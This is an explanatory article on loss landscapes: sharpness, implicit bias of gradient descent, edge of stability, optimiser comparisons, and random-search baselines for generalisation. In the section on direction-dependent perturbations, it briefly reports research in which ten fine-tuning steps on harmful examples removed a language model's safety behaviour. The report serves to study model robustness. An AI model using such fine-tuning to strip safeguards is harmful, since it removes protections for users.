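# Shaping the loss landscape: how objectives, penalties and data decide which solution training finds

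## What is a loss landscape, and what does it mean to shape it?

A neural network's loss is a number that measures how badly it does on its training data. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss for every setting of the network's weights. Training starts at some point on this surface and moves downhill. When a network has many weights, many points are about equally low, and networks at different low points can treat new inputs differently. Shaping the landscape means choosing the objective, penalties and data so that training ends at a low point where the network behaves as the designer wants.

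### Weights, loss and descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Small test networks have tens of thousands of them, and large language models have billions. The values of the weights determine which function the network computes, such as one from pictures to labels or from text to probabilities for the next word. The loss measures the network's error, usually averaged over the training examples. Each example contributes the squared gap between the output and the right answer or, in classifiers and language models, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer.

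The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent computes this list, moves every weight a small distance against its slope, and repeats. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, point out that each slope is calculated as if the other weights stayed fixed. Because the step moves all the weights at once, it tends to overshoot.

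Computing the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the path noisy. AdamW, which *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the standard optimiser for language models, also keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large gradients and weights with small ones take steps of similar size. Separately, it applies weight decay, shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. Muon, a competing optimiser that handles a matrix of weights as a whole, is part of some frontier recipes, including the Kimi K2 line.

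### A landscape in two weights

Take a network with one input x and two layers of one weight each, a and b, so that its output is abx. Give it a single training example, input 1 with target 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the loss is zero along the hyperbola ab = 1, which has two branches. The upper branch drops steeply beside the vertical axis, passes through (1, 1) and (4, 1/4), and gets closer to the horizontal axis as it continues right. The lower branch is its mirror image, where a and b are both negative. Each branch is the floor of a valley. At the origin, between the valleys, the loss is 1 and the surface is a saddle. It falls towards the branches along the line a = b and rises along the line a = −b.

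The slopes of the loss with respect to a and b are 2(ab − 1)b and 2(ab − 1)a. At (2, 1) the loss is 1 and the gradient is (2, 4), so a step with learning rate 0.1 leads to (1.8, 0.6), where the loss is 0.0064. Further steps settle near (1.79, 0.56). A run from (1, 2) settles at the mirror point, near (0.56, 1.79).

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the surface curves. On the curve of solutions it is

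$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2b^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along two perpendicular directions. Their product is the determinant, 4a²b² − 4, which is zero because ab = 1. Their sum is the trace, 2(a² + b²). So the eigenvalues are 0, in the direction (a, −b) along the valley floor, and 2(a² + b²), in the direction (b, a) straight up the valley's side.

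Sharpness, the larger eigenvalue, is therefore 4 at (1, 1), 2(16 + 1/16), or about 32.1, at (4, 1/4), and about 20,000 at (100, 1/100). It has no upper limit, as Gan (2026) notes in *Product-Stability* for losses of this form, even though every point on the curve computes the same function. By the classical rule that Gan starts from, gradient descent settles at a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. That limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) but only about 0.062 at (4, 1/4). Other papers measure sharpness differently, as *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) notes before choosing the largest eigenvalue.

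A basin is a connected region around a solution where the loss stays within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the basin around (1, 1) is the strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The strip is about 0.14 wide at (1, 1), narrows to 0.05 at (4, 1/4), and continues without end, so this basin is not shaped like a bowl. The lower branch has a separate basin, because any path between the branches crosses an axis, where ab = 0 and the loss is 1.

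The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A zero curvature makes it infinite, so in practice one uses the smallest non-zero curvature instead, as *Balanced LoRA* (2026), a paper on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, does for its two-factor problem. The toy valley has only one non-zero curvature, so the effect of a large condition number is easier to see in a long narrow bowl such as ½(100u² + v²), where it is 100. Gradient descent diverges along the steep direction u at learning rates above 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, one step takes u to zero, but v shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve.

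### Why solutions form connected sets

One equation in two unknowns has a curve of solutions, and the same counting applies to large networks. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers a network with n weights and a smooth formula, trained with squared error on d examples with one target number each, where n is larger than d. If any weights fit the data exactly, then, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the training data, the set of all weights that do is a smooth surface of n − d dimensions. Each example imposes one equation, and each equation removes one dimension. At a solution where the equations are independent, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. A million weights and 50,000 such examples would leave 950,000 flat directions. The survey of earlier work in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural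 networks* (2026) reports that measured Hessians are broadly similar, with most eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones.

Cooper's theorem gives the dimension of the set but doesn't establish whether it is in one piece. The toy curve has two separate pieces, which extra weights can join. With a second hidden unit, the network's output becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the loss is zero whenever the two products sum to 1. Starting from a₁ = b₁ = 1 with the second pair at zero, we can gradually increase a₂b₂ to 1 while reducing the first pair to zero. We can then reverse the change, this time making a₁ and b₁ both negative. This moves the first pair from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) while the loss stays at zero. For networks in general, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that such sets are connected when the activation function is smooth, and cites experiments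 that found paths of almost constant low loss between separately trained networks.

These theorems apply only loosely to language models. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, and pretraining usually uses far more words than the model has weights. Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset is closer to the setting Cooper describes.

All solutions of (ab − 1)² behave alike, so a second example is needed to show that solutions with equal training loss can behave differently on new inputs. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ records whether an object is round and x₂ whether it is red, and is trained on one round red object with target 1. Every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. For a round green object, the output is w₁, which is 1 if the network uses only shape, 0 if it uses only colour, and another value if it uses both. The Hessian does not distinguish these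 solutions, because it is the same at all of them, with eigenvalues 0 and 4. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, make the same point for linear networks of any depth. When the training inputs do not span every direction in input space, minima that compute different functions can have exactly the same loss around them.

Large networks have plenty of such freedom. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) recall in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that networks with far more weights than training examples fit random labels as easily as true ones. A network that has memorised random labels has a perfect training score but makes useless predictions on new inputs.

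### What a designer can change

Six choices are open to whoever trains the network. Some alter the surface and others only the route across it.

| Choice | In the toy examples | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Use the absolute value of ab − 1 in place of its square: the valley's sides change shape, its floor stays at ab = 1 | Surface |
| Added penalty | Add 0.1(a² + b²): the two curves of lowest points shrink to two points, (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95) | Surface |
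| Data | Add a round green object with target 0: only w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 now fits | Surface |
| Architecture | Replace the product ab by one weight c: the same functions, but a single solution and no valley | Surface, and the space beneath it |
| Starting point | Begin at (2, 1) or at (1, 2) | Route |
| Optimiser | Use a learning rate above 0.062: descent can no longer settle at (4, 1/4) | Route |

The starting point matters most in fine-tuning, which begins from the weights of an already trained model and often ends close to them. Where many solutions have similarly low loss, the optimiser's path decides which one training finds. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the choice of optimiser, like architecture and data, is a way to give a model particular properties. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained the same four small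 networks on handwritten digits with SGD and with a method that also uses curvature. In three of the four networks, the loss barriers between solutions were higher for the second method than for SGD.

The distinction between surface and route is not always clear, as weight decay shows. Under plain SGD, shrinking every weight by a fraction λ at each step gives the same updates as adding a penalty of (λ/2η) times the sum of squared weights to the loss, so it can be called a change of either surface or route. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, proved that this equivalence fails for optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient is rescaled too, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate, which no setting of the ordinary penalty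 can reproduce. If the rescaling were fixed, a penalty that counts some weights more than others could reproduce it, but the rescaling changes at every step, so the matching surface would have to change too.

Describing training as descent on a fixed surface is slightly inaccurate for SGD, because each batch has its own surface and the loss landscape is their average. The description is less accurate still when a reward is computed on the model's own outputs, because those outputs change as the model does.

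### What the hill-and-valley picture leaves out

We can't see a surface over a million dimensions, so a plot shows the loss along a line, or over a plane, through a trained network. The loss over a plane is L(θ + αη + βδ). Here η and δ are two chosen directions, and α and β are the distances moved along them. Much of what the plot shows depends on which directions are chosen. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that an author can keep sampling random directions until the plot looks nice and publish only that one.

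Even an accurate slice of a loss landscape can mislead. When (ab − 1)² is plotted along the straight line from (1, 1) to (4, 1/4), the two ends look equally sharp, with a curvature of about 1.06 each, but their true sharpness is 4 and 32.1. The loss also rises to 0.32 between them, although a path of zero loss connects them along the curved valley. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that, in a two-layer network of this kind, the two ends look equally sharp whichever sharp minimum is compared with the flattest.

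Random slices can make a saddle look like a minimum. A level point is a saddle if the surface curves upward in some directions and downward in even one other. Böttcher and Wheeler built a test function with a level point that curves upward in 1,000 directions and downward in several hundred others, then cut 10,000 random planes through it. Only about 0.5% of the planes showed a saddle. Each random direction mixes a little of every curvature, so the plot shows something close to their sum. Here the upward curvature outweighs the downward, so most plots curve only upward.

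They also found saddles that looked like minima in trained image classifiers. Training had left ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights, at a point with curvatures ranging from −16.4 to 5,007.9. Curvatures of both signs make that point a saddle, but random slices showed it as a minimum. In DenseNet-121, which has about seven million weights, following the downward direction led to a point where the training loss was more than ten times lower but the loss on test images was large. So the point where training stops may not be a minimum, and reducing the training loss further can make the model worse.

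How much a language model's performance changes when its weights move can depend heavily on the direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each and measured their benchmark scores. Along random directions, the scores held steady for some distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction, found by deliberate search, they collapsed almost at once. The flat region is partly a result of scoring answers as right or wrong; the surface is smooth when measured by the probabilities the models assign. The difference between directions is harder to dismiss, and it matters because fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. In one of the three models, they also followed the directions that fine-tuning takes. Training on data similar to the original looked much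 like a random direction, while ten steps on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's safety behaviour but left its mathematics and coding intact.

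## Which solution does gradient descent reach when nothing is added to the loss?

The loss (ab − 1)² is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so where training ends on that curve depends on the starting point and the optimiser. Researchers call the tendency to reach some solutions rather than others an implicit bias, because no term in the loss produces it. They can calculate this bias exactly in a few simple models, but most of the evidence for large networks comes from experiments.

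### What the starting point fixes

As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve, the gradient flow, along which the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2(ab-1)b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2(ab-1)a.$$

The rate of change of a² − b² is 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt). Both products equal −4(ab − 1)ab, so they cancel, and a² − b² stays at its starting value.

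At (4, 0.1) that value is 15.99. The only solution on the upper branch with the same value is at about (4.01, 0.25), so the run ends there. The sharpness there is 32.2, eight times the sharpness at (1, 1), but the flow does not move the weights along the valley towards the flatter solution. A run can reach (1, 1) only if it starts with a and b equal and positive.

The end point affects the outputs in the shape-and-colour example, though not in this network. The loss in that example is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which always has the same slope with respect to both weights, so gradient descent changes them equally and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Runs from (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) both fit the training data perfectly, but the first ends at (0.8, 0.2) and gives a round green object the output 0.8, while the second ends at (0.2, 0.8) and gives the same object 0.2.

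With steps of ordinary size, a² − b² is no longer quite constant. Gan gives the exact change. For this loss, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²(ab − 1)². The run from (2, 1) in the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.1, began with a² − b² = 3, and the first step multiplied this difference by 0.96. The run therefore ended near (1.79, 0.56), while the flow would have ended near (1.82, 0.55). The correction is small here, but it grows with the square of both the learning rate and the error, ab − 1.

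### Smallest norm, largest margin, low rank

Three classical results describe the implicit bias of gradient descent in simple models. The result for least squares has a short proof. Take a linear model with more weights than examples. Write the examples' inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets as y, and suppose that some weights w fit exactly. The loss ‖Xw − y‖² has the gradient 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the input vectors. A run that starts at w = 0 therefore only ever adds up multiples of input vectors, and the fit it converges to has the form ŵ = Xᵀc for some c. Any other exact fit is ŵ + v, where Xv = 0. Then ŵ·v = c·(Xv) = 0, so the two parts are perpendicular and

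$$\|\hat w + v\|^2 = \|\hat w\|^2 + \|v\|^2.$$

Every other fit has a larger norm, so gradient descent has found the fit with the smallest norm. This holds if gradient descent starts at zero and the learning rate is small enough for the run to converge. By the same argument, gradient descent from any other starting point finds the fit nearest to that point.

For the round red object, the smallest-norm fit is (½, ½), which relies equally on shape and colour. But this depends on the units. If we record red as 2 instead of 1, the fits satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 and the one with the smallest norm is (0.2, 0.4), so the prediction for a round green object falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Gradient descent from zero relies most on the features with the largest numbers, whether or not those features matter.

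When a linear boundary can separate the two classes, logistic regression, a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, has no finite minimiser, as Gan notes. Each example contributes log(1 + e^(−m)) to the loss, where the margin m is w·x for a positive example and −w·x for a negative one. Once all margins are positive, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without bound, and only their direction can converge.

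Each example's share of the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m), where m is its margin, so as the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins outweigh all the others. The weights therefore turn towards the largest-margin separator, the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. With 100 positive examples at (5, 1) and one negative example at (−1, −1), the positive examples dominate the gradient early in training, but in the limit the weights point along (1, 1), a direction determined by the negative example alone. The starting weights don't affect this limiting direction. Margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, however, so real training may stop long before the direction has settled.

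Matrix factorisation extends the toy network by replacing a and b with matrices, whose product has to match a table of numbers. Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in the top row, 2 at the lower left, and an unknown fourth entry. Any number fits there, but only 4 makes the second row a multiple of the first, which gives the table rank one, the lowest possible here. When the matrices start with very small entries, gradient descent fills in a number close to 4, and smaller starting entries bring it closer.

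This happens because components of the product grow from near zero at different speeds. If the components do not interact and the two factors start equal, a component of size s with target σ follows ds/dt = 4s(σ − s), so at first it grows exponentially at a rate of 4σ. If two components with targets 3 and 1 both start at one millionth, the one with target 1 is still at about 0.00014 when the other reaches half its target. If the first component to grow can fit all the known entries, the error vanishes before the others become noticeable. Starting with large components removes this delay, and the bias toward low rank disappears with it.

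These results hold only under specific conditions, and they don't establish which solution a language model reaches. The smallest-norm proof requires an output that is linear in the weights. It carries over approximately to networks whose weights barely move during training, which Pascanu and colleagues call the lazy regime, as opposed to the regime where networks learn new features. For some deeper networks, theorems about cross-entropy guarantee only that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not have the largest margin. The low-rank proofs for incomplete tables require extra conditions on the data.

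### What the learning rate rules out

Near a solution, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the valley floor along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, further out than before. This is why there is a classical limit on the learning rate. It also means that a learning rate of 0.1 excludes every solution with a sharpness (largest curvature) above 20.

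A run that starts near an excluded solution must move elsewhere or diverge. The table shows gradient descent on (ab − 1)² from (4, 0.1) at several learning rates.

| Learning rate | Sharpness limit, 2/η | End point | Sharpness there | Highest loss on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | None | (4.01, 0.25) | 32.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 40 | (4.00, 0.25) | 32.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.07 | 28.6 | (3.43, 0.29) | 23.7 | 2.5 |
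| 0.1 | 20 | (−0.97, −1.03) | 4.0 | 27 |
| Above 0.124 | Below 16.2 | Does not settle | – | – |

At a step size of 0.07, the nearby solution is too sharp for gradient descent to settle there. The weights bounce across the valley, the error grows, and the large error makes a² − b² shrink. The weights drift along the valley until they reach a part flat enough to settle in. At a step size of 0.1, they bounce so far that they cross to the other branch.

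Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that this happens for losses of this kind. Converted to (ab − 1)², their theorem covers learning rates η up to 2/(a² + b² + 4) or 1/6, whichever is smaller, where a and b are the starting values. Gradient descent then converges from almost every start to a solution where a² + b² is at most 1/η. In one of their experiments, a and b were vectors of ten weights with starting lengths of 18 and 0.09. The distance between the vectors fell from about 18 to 0.015 during training, so the final solution was almost perfectly balanced. They also proved convergence for one kind of rank-one matrix problem, but for general matrix factorisation they only observed the balancing.

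Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, showed that larger learning rates do not reliably lead to flatter solutions close to the largest rate that still converges. They derived that rate exactly, and for the start in the table it is 0.124, about twice the classical limit at the nearest solution. Close to it, the learning rate still limits sharpness to 2/η, but starting points within an arbitrarily small region can lead to solutions of any sharpness below that limit, or to the saddle at the origin. Knowing the start more precisely therefore does not make the outcome predictable.

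### The edge of stability

In real networks, unlike in the toy valley, sharpness tends to rise over a long run. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with plain gradient descent, computing each gradient on the whole training set, and measured the sharpness during training. It kept rising as long as it was below 2/η. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 small photographs at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

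The loss kept falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, even though the run should have diverged at that point according to the classical analysis. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it across a range of architectures and tasks. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit of 300. With very small steps, the sharpness of one image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so the learning rate was limiting it in ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why sharpness rises, and they do not claim that sharper solutions predict worse.

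With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops again near the end of training. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to growing margins, citing 2018 work by Soudry and colleagues on separable data. An example that the network classifies with a large margin adds little curvature.

Researchers have explained this behaviour theoretically in two-weight models, though the details depend on the loss. Gan proved that for a class of losses of the product ab, which includes binary cross-entropy, a run that starts slightly above the limit can settle just below it, with a gap proportional to the learning rate. The theorem doesn't cover squared error. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that matrix factorisation often ends well below the limit. The run at a learning rate of 0.07 does too, with a sharpness of 23.7 against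 a limit of 28.6. They built a different small function to reproduce the closer match that experimenters see in networks.

Even in networks, sharpness matches the predicted limit less closely than the 2021 experiments suggested. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on the same photographs with 13 optimisers at five learning rates each, again without random batches, and compared the measured sharpness with each optimiser's predicted limit. With plain gradient descent, sharpness stayed between 0.90 and 1.62 times the limit, and the ratio grew with the learning rate. With Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay, the ratio was typically 0.96. With AdaGrad, an older optimiser that also rescales each weight's gradient, it reached 21.

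Their explanation is that the limit concerns the steepest direction, while the actual steps may point mostly elsewhere. They propose measuring the curvature along the step itself and taking the ratio of the loss this curvature adds to the reduction predicted from the slope. The typical ratio never rose much above 1 for any optimiser. This is partly automatic, because the ratio is below 1 for any step that follows a downward slope and lowers the loss. But the measurements undermine the idea that a learning rate of η guarantees a sharpness near 2/η whatever the optimiser.

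With random batches, the learning rate determines sharpness even less precisely. Cohen and colleagues report that sharpness under SGD does not settle at any fixed value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower.

### Comparing optimisers

Two optimisers can start from the same weights and reach zero loss on the same data, yet produce networks that compute different functions. In the earlier example of the round object with a recorded redness of 2, gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4). Under Adam, the gradient for w₂ is still always twice the gradient for w₁, but Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so both weights change by the same amount at each step. If the run settles, it ends at (⅓, ⅓), apart from a tiny effect of the constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. For the round green object, the network trained with gradient descent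 outputs 0.2 and the one trained with Adam outputs 0.33.

Pascanu and colleagues argue that the field has judged optimisers too narrowly by speed, and they want designers to exploit such differences. In one example, they trained a small network on three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changes in one weight affect the gradients of others. They started all three from identical weights and tuned each optimiser's settings separately. The network trained with Shampoo forgot the least of the earlier versions, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In a second test, the network saw the digits two at a time. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy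 on earlier pairs.

These are small illustrations, as Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge, and the training data change partway through. They show that the choice of optimiser affects forgetting, not that it affects which of several equally good solutions training reaches on one fixed task.

The same paper gives another example, about sparsity. If an optimiser multiplies each weight's update by a power of that weight's size, small weights hardly move, and training ends with a few large weights and many near zero. The toy network behaves similarly, because when a and b are equal, the product ab changes at a rate proportional to its own size. Replacing a single weight with a product of two therefore has much the same effect as changing the optimiser. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge the objection this raises to their position, that a change of architecture might achieve whatever a change of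 optimiser can. They answer that for a large pretrained model the architecture is already fixed, while the optimiser for fine-tuning can still be chosen.

The previous section cited the higher loss barriers found in an experiment on handwritten digits. That experiment compared SGD with L-BFGS on the same task. L-BFGS is a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature from recent gradients and uses it to choose each step's direction. The experimenters trained each of four networks from 75 random starts per method and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. To measure barriers, they drew 300 pairs of solutions from each set and searched for a low-loss path between each pair.

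L-BFGS reached considerably lower training loss in all four networks, but its best loss on test images was only comparable to SGD's. In three of the four, test loss rose sharply as L-BFGS continued training. Its weights were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.73 against SGD's 0.32 in the recurrent network and 0.23 against 0.14 in the fully connected one. Part of this difference came from L-BFGS fitting the training data more closely. At the point of lowest test loss in each run, the two methods' solutions were hard to tell apart in two networks but remained distinct in the recurrent network and the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input.

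This is decent evidence that the training method affects which solution small networks reach, but it does not isolate the effect of using curvature. SGD used random batches of 64 images, while L-BFGS used the whole training set and searched for the best length of each step, so noise and step length also differed. Measuring how much any optimiser contributes would also require a baseline of networks that fit the data but were found without an optimiser, for instance by sampling weights at random, and the comparison lacks one.

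## Does the credit for generalisation belong to the optimiser or to the landscape?

The comparison of SGD with L-BFGS lacked a baseline, which researchers can get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. If most of these networks also do well on new inputs, almost any search would find a good solution, and the landscape explains the generalisation. If few do, the optimiser must be selecting the good ones.

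*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) precisely states the idea that the landscape is responsible for generalisation, which researchers call the volume hypothesis. The volume of a set of weights is the probability that weights drawn from a chosen distribution fall in that set, given that they fit the training data. According to the hypothesis, weights that generalise well have far more volume than weights that don't.

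In the shape-and-colour network, the training example fixes the sum of the two weights but does not constrain their difference. If we draw w₁ and w₂ from a standard normal distribution and keep the pairs that sum to almost exactly 1, the output for a round green object averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Gradient descent starting from zero weights gives exactly 0.5 every time. Networks with hidden layers can be different, because many settings of their weights compute the same function and some functions have far more such settings than others.

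### Guess and check

Some solutions fit the training data but generalise badly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, produced some deliberately by training small networks with a "poisoned" loss, which pushed the networks to fit 11 training examples while failing on five test examples. Ordinary SGD rarely finds such solutions. The usual explanation was that something in SGD itself steers training away from them, and Chiang and colleagues tested this by training networks without SGD.

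Chiang and colleagues' simplest substitute for SGD, guess and check, draws every weight uniformly at random, checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and repeats until one does. It uses no gradients, so it can't have any bias that comes from following them. They found that, with small training sets, guess and check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

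The training sets had to be small because the method takes so much computation. A function that labels images by coin toss gets all n two-way labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 images and one in 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks don't follow this rule exactly, but the computation needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

### Separating SGD from the architecture

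Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the close match to SGD's starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so once a network classifies its training examples correctly, the cross-entropy and its gradient are already near zero. SGD then almost stops, with the class boundary still close to some of the examples.

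The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number therefore rescales the outputs without changing which class scores highest.

For the main comparison, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks from each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that matches the size of the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD's average rose to 96.3% while guess and check's stayed about the same. They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training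 improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

These numbers support both sides to some extent. A coin toss would score 50%, so random networks that fit 16 images gain about 33 points from their architecture alone, and SGD adds about 13.5 more. But that addition cuts the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. A typical random solution to this task is much better than chance but much worse than a trained one, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the hypothesis.

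Changing the size of the network helps to separate the optimiser's influence from the landscape's. Peleg and Hein varied the width (the number of units per layer) and depth (the number of layers) of three kinds of network, trained on pairs of classes from two image datasets. For each training set size, they averaged over 100 networks per method that fit the training data, and repeated the experiment on four random subsets of the images. Wider networks did better under SGD, but guess and check scored about the same at every width, and its chance of finding a network that fit the data hardly changed. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins as the networks grew wider. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and worse or no better under SGD, so they attribute this effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general,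 since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess and check too. The disagreement comes from how the two groups compared networks. A fair comparison of losses has to correct for the scale of the weights, which affects the cross-entropy but not the predicted classes. Chiang's group divided the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, then compared networks with similar corrected loss. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, measured on the data, the trend with width reversed. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on test accuracy, which needs no correction.

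### What random weights compute

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) object to the phrase "loss landscapes" in the title of the 2023 paper. They reproduced its result with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not with a network designed to have no bias towards simple functions. They attribute the result to the parametrisation, the rule that turns weights into a function.

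The toy network abx shows how much this rule matters. If we draw a single weight c uniformly between −1 and 1, the function cx is nearly flat, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.1, in 10% of draws. If we draw a and b the same way and use their product as the slope, the share rises to 33%. This difference arises without any loss, and although both networks can represent the same functions.

Teney and colleagues measured the same kind of effect in larger networks. They drew random weights, computed the network's output on a grid of inputs, and scored the complexity of the resulting pattern by the frequencies of the waves that make it up, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compresses. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size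 increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, kept complexity low. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, raised it. Width had no effect, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding for guess and check.

One "unbiased" network outputs a weighted sum of waves in which every frequency is equally likely, so with random weights it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can fit it to training data, but it is practically useless on new inputs. So neither low training loss nor gradient descent is enough for generalisation if the architecture isn't biased towards suitable functions.

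A preference for simple functions can also be wrong for the task. ReLU networks trained on a rapidly alternating pattern, based on remainders after division, reached perfect training accuracy but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other units learned the pattern after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier on the units' inputs. In another experiment, the label matched both a handwritten digit and a band of colour. Networks that preferred simple functions relied on the colour. This default solution is a shortcut if the designer wants the network to recognise the digit, and networks with an intermediate preference for simplicity did best on the digit.

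The objection is partly about terminology, since a loss landscape is a surface over the weights and so already depends on the parametrisation. But it also matters in practice, because changing the loss may barely affect the balance of volumes, while a different activation function may reverse it.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Experiments with guess and check are limited to tiny datasets, so some researchers have turned to models simple enough for proofs. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, where the target is an unknown low-rank matrix and the training data are a limited number of measurements of it. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the factors get wider, until a solution that fits the data is no better than a single random draw. For normally distributed weights, the benefit of fitting the data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square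 root of the width.

The two-by-two table from the previous section, with known entries 1, 2 and 2, shows why. Each entry of a wide random product is a sum of many small random terms, and as the width grows, the entries behave more and more like independent normal variables. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth, but gradient descent from small starting weights would still fill it in with a number close to 4. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the hidden matrix for a two-layer linear model with suitable measurements, so in that case generalisation is provably due to the optimiser.

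Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices together stretches one direction much more than the others, so the product approaches rank one, which would put a 4 in the last place of this table. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a poor solution falls in inverse proportion to depth. The theorem doesn't cover the two-by-two table, because it requires measurements that respond to every low-rank matrix, and the three known entries would all be zero for a table whose only non-zero entry is the fourth. It also assumes a linear network, rescaled weights and a true matrix of rank one. Random deep products succeed here because they tend towards rank one, which is the rank of the true matrix.

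| Setting | Method | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image tasks (Peleg and Hein) | Guess and check | About the same | Worse |
| Small image tasks | SGD | Better | The same or worse |
| Matrix factorisation (Alexander and colleagues) | Guess and check | Falls to chance | Approaches perfect |
| Matrix factorisation | Gradient descent | Good throughout | Good throughout |

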